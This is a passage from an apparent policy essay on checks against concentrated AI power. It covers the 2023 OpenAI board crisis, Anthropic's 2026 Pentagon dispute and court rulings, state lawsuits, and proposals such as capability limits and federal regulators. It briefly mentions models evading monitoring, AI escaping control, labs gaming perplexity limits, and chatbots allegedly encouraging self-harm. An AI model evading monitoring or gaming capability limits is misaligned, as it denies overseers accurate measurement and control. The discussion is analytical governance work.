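AI agents could help people who are still useful to a ruler use their leverage much better than they do now, perhaps soon enough to win lasting rights. But the agents would do much less for people whose refusal to cooperate no longer hurt him, so Krier's proposal does not refute the argument from lost leverage.

The agents might also depend on the companies whose power they are supposed to balance. Krier expects many agents to descend from a few large models. He argues that competition will keep them honest, because customers can switch easily and will abandon an agent that serves somebody else. This should work well for faults that customers notice, such as bad deals on insurance, but less well if an agent gave slightly slanted advice about a new law or failed to mention that the neighbours were organising against its maker. Customers might not suspect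 anything, and rival companies with the same interest in the law might slant their advice the same way.

Residents could avoid some of this by building their agents on models with published weights. No company could change those models remotely, and outsiders could examine them for bias. But the residents would still have to run them on somebody's chips.

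## Disputes over AI companies, 2023 to 2026: who checked whom

The companies that build AI still depend on staff, investors, customers and governments, who can each withhold something the companies need. Between 2023 and 2026, several of these groups tested how much power this gave them. Employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, overturned a decision by its board. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused terms the Pentagon demanded and then fought it in court. In autumn 2026, state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and a mixed group of public figures denounced Anthropic.

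### OpenAI's staff against its board

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Investors had put billions into a for-profit subsidiary but had no vote on who ran the company. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive, a power the founders had intended as a check on the profit motive.

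On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the reporter Keach Hagey, gives one example. Altman had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The board gave the staff no such examples at the time. Fortune (2023) reported that a senior manager told employees the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices.

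OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman, and offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

On Monday the staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 employees had signed at first, more than 700 by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*) and 747 of the 770 by the end of the day (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, which left three directors holding out. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed, warned that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left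 to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

Late on Tuesday, the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

The staff won because they could take away almost everything the board governed, though nobody had shown that the board lacked the right to dismiss him. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a well-paid job and changed nothing. The growing list of names helped the staff to solve this coordination problem, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose much less if they failed. In the river example, a village would lose 8 bushels if its refusal failed, so it had to be 62 per cent confident that enough others would refuse the levy. If it had stood to lose only half a bushel, a 1 in 11 chance would have been enough.

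Fortune relayed a report that investors also planned to press the board by joining Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. It is therefore hard to say how much of the revolt was loyalty to Altman and how much was self-interest.

Myerson's council could restrain a ruler because its members were the captains he needed in battle. OpenAI's directors could depose their chief executive, but the people the company needed sided with him. The public, whom the nonprofit existed to serve, was unorganised and had nothing to withhold. A critic of Altman could say that people with money in the subsidiary had captured the charity. His supporters could answer that the staff had stopped a handful of directors from wrecking a company for reasons the directors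 would not explain. The board's silence helped his supporters, since evidence of misleading statements about safety might at least have divided the staff.

The formal check still exists, but it has changed. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal powers over the charity. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of it and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Most of the rest went to staff and other investors. The foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, but at the start most of the same people sat on both boards. A future board that dismissed a popular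 chief executive could face the same threat from the staff. It might also face public shareholders, since OpenAI was preparing to list its shares by October 2026, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon had more formal power over Anthropic than OpenAI's board had over its staff, because it could choose its suppliers and had legal powers to exclude them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine would attack without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses"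 instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. That claim was hard to reconcile with his threat to label the company a security risk.

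Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so publicly. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also told military contractors to have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

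The Pentagon could do this because it had alternatives. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Anthropic was like a merchant who leaves Bruges while his rivals keep trading. If every leading developer had kept the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to drop them or use weaker models.

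But officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, which agencies including the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

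Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law the Pentagon had used. Many outsiders supported it in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, although their employers compete with Anthropic. So did 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, the left-leaning American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Only one outsider, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the government.

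These groups did not have to agree about autonomous weapons. A trade association may only want to protect its members from sudden blacklisting, and a civil liberties group may care mainly about the right to criticise the government. Anthropic lost this case despite the number of briefs.

### The case that Anthropic is a security risk

The Pentagon warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. It later dropped that claim, because Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems.

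The remaining argument concerns future models. Anthropic shapes what Claude will refuse to do by training it, and nobody can reliably predict from a model's weights what it will do in every situation. The company could therefore deliver a new version that refused an order at a critical moment. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology is a danger even if it does not intend sabotage. It also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people.

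The last point is the strongest. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors, and a company with good limits today could adopt worse ones tomorrow. But any power to refuse is a risk to whoever gives the orders, and the king of France could have made the same objection to Viscount Dorte's refusal. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. It is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

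The technical problem is also not unique to Anthropic. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. A supplier that openly states its limits may even be easier to plan around than one with no written limits. The government said Anthropic was different because it could no longer trust the company.

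### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given it no fair chance to respond first. The Pentagon had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company in two years of working with it. Lin blocked the wider bans but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

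On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The rulings differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The other covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

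The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, since it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating. The memo supports both views, because it lists both the refusal and the publicity among its reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had meant to stop hostile and deceptive conduct, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review reads the ruling almost as broadly, noting that a software company could qualify as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. If that reading is right, the government can now punish almost any supplier that resists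 it, which may matter more than one contract.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies and civilian customers may use it.

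### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They came from both main parties and acted together, but each filed a separate case in a court of their own state. Florida had sued in June.

The attorneys general allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe, even for children, while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

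The eight states suing OpenAI get their leverage from consumer protection law, which long predates chatbots, so they did not have to wait for new legislation. *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, in The Free Press Journal, quotes Kris Kobach of Kansas as saying the states would not "hold our breath" for a federal law. Filing separate cases also makes the group harder to defeat, because OpenAI has to win or settle all of them. But each state can accept its own settlement, so the company could divide them by offering some of them favorable terms.

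Fewer officials sued than complained. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general signed a letter asking AI companies for better safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A lawsuit takes years of staff time and money, far more than signing a letter, and a state that doesn't sue may still benefit if other states' lawsuits lead OpenAI to change ChatGPT everywhere. Some of the 42 may instead have been satisfied with the companies' response, or may still sue.

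OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect, but that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI also offered to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The suits had produced no known ruling or settlement by early December. Courts seem more likely to order changes in how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT or treats children than to halt a line of research, because research has little to do with what consumers were told.

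### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has undercut its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. In February Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

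At least 80 prominent people had signed a petition about Anthropic's IPO when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants AI development to slow down, and accelerationists, who want it to go faster. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, also signed.

Burke thought people needed common opinions and affections to act together, but these signers needed only a common target. That made the coalition easy to assemble but may make it hard to use, because its members would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do next. Someone who fears self-improving AI may want Anthropic to stop building it, while an accelerationist may object mainly to one company gaining power by asking for regulation.

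OpenAI's employees had also signed a letter, but theirs made a demand and said what would happen if the board refused. The signers of the November statement could make no comparable threat and depended on others, such as investors, customers or future employees, to treat Anthropic differently. Tegmark urged investors to think twice before buying its shares the day before they were due to start trading. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

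Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. In September a spokesperson had answered similar suspicions by saying the company had called for regulation for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Since its early years, Anthropic has also argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Any developer could make the same argument about its rivals, which could keep them all racing.

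The statement has had no visible effect so far, but only three weeks have passed. It could still affect whom Anthropic can hire or how legislators treat the company's advice, and a share price would not show either effect.

### Exit, courts and reputation

| Leverage | Who used it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to leave | OpenAI's staff | The board reinstated Altman within five days |
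| Refusal to supply | Anthropic | The Pentagon turned to other suppliers |
| Lawsuits against the government | Anthropic | One court blocked the wider bans; another upheld a narrower one |
| Consumer protection law | Eight attorneys general | No known ruling or settlement |
| Reputation | Signers of the statement | No visible effect on the share sale |

Threatening to leave was the fastest form of leverage because OpenAI's staff did not need to persuade a judge or the public. But only people whom a company needs can use it, and Stead and Hobbs warn in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that AI could free company leaders from depending on boards and senior executives. Anthropic's refusal failed, unlike the OpenAI staff's threat, mainly because the Pentagon could replace one supplier, while OpenAI could not replace 747 people.

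Courts helped a company that had no allies among its competitors. Judge Lin first suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. This protection depended on her reading of the law and on the government obeying her. It was also expensive, and a small supplier facing the same threat might have given in.

Four disputes are too few to show which kind of leverage usually works, and these became famous because they were unusual. Nobody counts the boards that were afraid to dismiss a chief executive, or the employee petitions that few people signed. The outcomes are also weak evidence about safety, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without Altman, or whether the Pentagon would have used Claude in the ways Anthropic feared.

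Each case was also a fight between powerful people, who revealed much of the evidence in the process. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, it would have had no reason to sue, and the public might never have learned what it had agreed to.

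## Proposals for organising control of advanced AI

In the disputes of 2023 to 2026, OpenAI's staff, Anthropic and the attorneys general used whatever leverage they happened to have. Others have tried to design better arrangements in advance, from a single world project to agreements among the companies. The same four tests apply to these designs: whether they can act, withstand capture, correct mistakes and leave people able to resist.

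### Bostrom's case for one centre

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for useful technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought people had avoided drawing one partly by luck. A nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to make, but nobody knew this until physicists had done the work. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, no government could have banned the ingredients.

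The danger depends on how many people could use such a technology. Suppose all 8 billion people could make the bomb, and each had a one in ten billion chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody would use it that year would be 55 per cent. If only 8 million people could make it, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

Bostrom described the world as one in which governments cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, no authority can make all governments cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon. He hypothesised that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He did not expect people to stop inventing things or to become uniformly kind, so he considered much stronger policing and global government. In his most extreme version of such policing, everyone wears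 a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings for signs that somebody is building a weapon.

Bostrom did not recommend building this system now, and he recognised that it could make a tyranny permanent. His argument has the same limit as Hobbes's, since it shows at most that near-total control would be better than devastation. Whether milder control would be enough depends on the technology. As long as training the most capable AI takes a large data centre, governments can monitor the data centres instead of people. Bostrom's argument would be much stronger if anyone could train a dangerous model on a home computer.

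### One project to build advanced AI

Some people want a single organisation to build the most advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all kinds of mental work. A year earlier, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build such systems. Either project could pause for safety work without losing ground to the competitors it had replaced, and would have only one set of secrets to guard.

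Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the national version for Forethought, a research group, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effects on safety unclear. Merging American companies would end the race between them, but might alarm China into racing harder. A government project could have better security, but would also attract more spies. Their main objection was that a single project would concentrate power, because it would have no rival able to check it and less need to share what it built. Several projects can watch and compete with one another, and each has a commercial reason to sell its best systems widely. They tentatively concluded that merging the companies would be a bad idea.

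Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, adds that a state with the leading models will find it hard to remain accountable to its citizens. A private company that owns the models may become rich enough to control politics, while a state that owns them may no longer need its citizens' consent. This repeats the argument from lost leverage, which applies most strongly to a government with the only advanced AI.

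Rivals are an imperfect check. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms did not stop OpenAI from making its own deal. Competition makes it harder for one organisation to rule everybody, but it doesn't necessarily make the competitors more careful.

An international project would at least give several governments a say. Forethought's researchers have suggested modelling one on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the vote, and a later agreement capped each member's share at 40 per cent. A great power may accept such an arrangement because it starts with most of the control. But votes do little to stop a government from seizing the data centres on its territory. The planners behind the Baruch Plan foresaw the same danger for atomic plants.

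### Buterin's case for spreading the technology

Vitalik Buterin argues in *Balance of Power* (2025) that societies should make powerful technology spread faster. In the past, he writes, the largest organisations were kept from taking over because they became clumsy as they grew, and because their knowledge leaked out as staff changed jobs and rivals copied products. Automation reduces the clumsiness because a large organisation needs fewer people to coordinate its work. Proprietary software reduces the leaks because a company can let everyone use a product without letting anyone see how it works or change it.

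A small advantage in growth can become a large advantage in resources if competitors can't copy the leader. Suppose one company has twice the resources of another, and its size lets it grow by 60 per cent a year while the smaller one grows by 40. After ten years, the larger company has nearly eight times as much as the smaller one. If the smaller company can also copy enough each year to make up a fifth of the difference between them, the larger company's resources fall towards one and a half times those of the smaller one.

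Buterin therefore wants governments to force more diffusion. They could ban non-compete agreements or tax more proprietary products at higher rates. He would also let outsiders build software that works with a company's service without its permission, so that users could, for example, read a social network through a program that filters it differently.

If the technology is dangerous, spreading it recreates Bostrom's problem. Buterin proposes developing defences at the same time, such as faster vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that programmers can prove is secure. This is a good answer to threats that are easy to defend against, but not to those where attack remains much easier than defence, and nobody knows in advance which threats those will be.

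Open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the trained files, offer a partial test of diffusion. Many of the best come from Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow the American developers. Followers can train on the output of American models, reuse methods others have paid to discover, or steal secrets. Diffusion therefore seems to halve the gap, but followers would have less to copy if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models.

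A six-month gap matters little to a school or a small business, but it could matter a great deal if the leading developers used those months to automate their own research and pull further ahead. Prewitt also thinks the gap may grow as developers run out of new general training data and progress depends more on buying computing power. Even a free model has to run on chips from an industry dominated by a few companies.

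Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, identifies political obstacles to decentralised AI. Developers expect to earn more from systems that work alone than from systems that help people work. Voters may prefer secure jobs and government payments to competing alongside AI while constantly aware of how little they are needed. Governments will not want to lose a means of control, and Leicht thinks they mostly let technologies decentralise when they have missed their importance. American officials, for instance, later tried to regain control over the running of the internet, mostly without success, but governments have already noticed AI. Leicht advises starting with small trials that work and separating civilian uses from military ones, though he suspects that the same systems will be best at both.

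### Coalitions of middle powers

Most governments can neither build the leading models nor stop others from building them. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers, influential states that are less powerful than the United States or China, should stop trying to produce every part of an AI industry at home. Liu proposes that they instead form small coalitions around the parts they already do well.

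Some of these parts, such as ASML's chip-making machines, are hard to replace. China produces more raw silicon than anyone else, but by Liu's figures Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon for its use. One supply chain for the optical parts of AI chips runs through Soitec in France, Tower Semiconductor in Israel, Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden. Liu hopes that coalitions built on such links would spread leverage evenly enough to deter a superpower from bullying any member.

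A supplier's leverage depends on whether other suppliers make the same part. If four countries make the same part, all four have to refuse to supply it before the buyer suffers. If each makes a different part and the product needs all of them, any one country can stop production. This gives every member of the coalition both bargaining power and a veto, so a superpower may need to win over only one government to paralyse the coalition.

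Leverage can also disappear when a government uses it. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. A threat to withhold parts may therefore work best if the coalition seldom carries it out and asks for something modest, such as access to models or a say in safety standards.

ASML shows a further difficulty. The Dutch government could in principle use the company's machines to bargain with Washington, but the United States, which supplies some of ASML's parts and much of Europe's defence, has persuaded the Dutch to restrict sales to China. The most valuable asset any middle power holds in the AI industry has so far served American policy. The idea of a coalition of middle powers is plausible, but its most important claim is untested, and Liu gives no case in which such a coalition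 changed what either superpower did with AI.

### Doctors, insurers and purchasers

Alex Chalmers, whose Cosmos Institute essay criticised community-owned AI, proposes that existing professions and other bodies set the terms on which people use AI in their own fields. Oncologists, for example, should govern its use in cancer medicine because they learn how a tool behaves by treating patients with it. A central regulator cannot collect this knowledge beforehand because it does not exist until doctors have used the tool.

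These bodies already have some power over AI companies. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on tools its members judge unsafe. An insurer can charge a doctor more for ignoring professional norms, and a public purchaser can refuse to buy systems that fall short of those norms. None of them needs a new law or treaty to do this. Chalmers expects that a company would find it harder to satisfy dozens of such bodies than to capture a single regulator.

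A reader of the essay objected that professions also protect their jobs. The fishing and farming communities that Elinor Ostrom studied had a stake in both using and preserving their resource, but taxi drivers who judge driverless cars have a reason to call them unsafe however safe they are. The objection is serious because a profession that controls entry to its own market is in much the same position as a merchant guild.

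Insurers help because their interests differ from the profession's. Suppose an AI tool would cut the malpractice claims against a doctor from £10,000 to £6,000 a year. An insurer can profit by offering a discount to doctors who use it, even if their colleagues want it to fail. But the discount is useless if the licensing body bans the tool. A profession's power to advise, or to set standards that others can test, is therefore much safer than an unrestricted power to forbid.

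Chalmers admits that no number of such bodies will end the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. He leaves the security of model weights and limits on dangerous capabilities to governments. Even the oversight of how AI is used has a gap, because AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. No licensing body covers that work, and the company is its own purchaser.

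Prewitt wants new organisations that could bargain with data, much as unions bargain with labour. His example is a public hospital system that trains a specialised model on a whole country's pooled medical records. The model would not need to lead the field in general, because no competitor would have the same records. Such a body would sometimes have to overrule individual members, as unions do, since a company could otherwise buy the data one person at a time. Prewitt acknowledges there are few successful precedents. His plan would give people bargaining power only as long as AI companies cannot get equally good data elsewhere.

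### Limits that companies set for themselves

The leading AI companies have begun to discuss restraining themselves. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety.

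On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, the safeguards would mainly concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to similar standards. Common limits are meant to solve this free-rider problem.

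OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next word, with lower values meaning better predictions. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

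Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. It ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using a general capability score that Anthropic calculates:

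| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Kaplan's second objection, that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained as good. His third was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

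These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose to do. A perplexity limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

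Kaplan would also measure finished models, test how well they can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and place outside auditors in companies. He suggests that companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

### Defection and collusion

An agreement among companies needs a way to detect cheating. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify who would enforce its proposed limits or what role governments would play. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Suppose breaking a limit earns a company $1 billion a month and its rivals take six months to notice. The company would gain $6 billion before anyone responded, so the agreement would hold only if losing the others' cooperation would cost it more than that. Auditors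 who could spot a breach within a month would cut the gain to $1 billion.

Anthropic's promises have the same weakness. In November it said it would delay the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when the training starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Anthropic's share prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but a prospectus is a poor way for rivals to monitor each other's promises.

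Companies outside the agreement also pose a problem. Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will therefore become a permanent argument against slowing down. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest the risk of slowing down is smaller than many people assume, because Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy.

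If the companies did keep their agreement, it might turn into a cartel. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced exhaust fumes. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation against pollution. AI companies that agreed to hold back their models could likewise spend less on research, keep prices up and set safety rules that only large firms can afford. OpenAI argues in the same proposal that competition helps prevent the concentration of power, and a badly designed limit would weaken that protection.

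People had the same worry about merchant guilds. The companies could reduce the danger by agreeing only on safety limits, publishing them, and letting someone who owns no shares in the industry decide when to raise them.

### Checks among people, states, firms and AI

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a scheme in which no single body controls AI. It treats certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. Calling them an actor means that people and institutions already have to adjust to what the systems decide, as when a bank freezes an account because an algorithm has flagged it. It does not mean that the systems are conscious.

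Each of the four has ways to restrain the others. People can vote officials out, strike against employers or refuse to use an AI system. The state can regulate businesses and ban or switch off AI. Businesses can lobby the state and limit what their AI systems can do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would strengthen these checks at two levels:

- **Local and competing bodies** would be able to experiment. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it.
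- **Central bodies** would prevent disasters and abuses. A regulator could demand documents from companies, the law would reserve decisions such as criminal sentences for people, and the state would build some AI infrastructure of its own.

The expiry dates are the most useful part. Normally somebody has to organise a campaign to remove a harmful system, and Olson's work explains why that campaign may never start. If the system's authority expires, its supporters have to organise to renew it instead. The local veto is less dangerous than the Polish one because a community that uses it blocks the system only for itself. But it cannot protect a town from AI run elsewhere.

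The weak point is the fourth actor, AI. *The Federalist 51* relied on personal ambition, and AI systems have no obvious equivalent. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list outpacing regulation and spreading misinformation among the ways AI might check the state, but these would weaken a government without making it behave better. If an AI system does what its owner wants, counting it as a separate actor only hides how much power the owner has.

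They admit that the scheme could become "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions. They want the central bodies to be small and strong, which makes sense but also makes those bodies the most attractive targets for capture.

### The regulator in the American bills

*The Strongest AI Bills Yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress put forward in late 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, so the states could still act if the federal regulator did not.

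The proposals differ in how much the regulator could do before something went wrong. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

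The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the companies' own problem, because evaluators inside every company could check whether a rival had really paused, which no company can do for itself. They could also see models that companies use internally and never release, which an approval rule for releases may miss. The main worry would be the evaluators' independence, since people who work beside the same engineers for years may come to see things as the engineers do. Rotating the evaluators, as Jo Freeman recommended for tasks within a group, would help. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, nearly three times as long as the present gap between American and Chinese developers.

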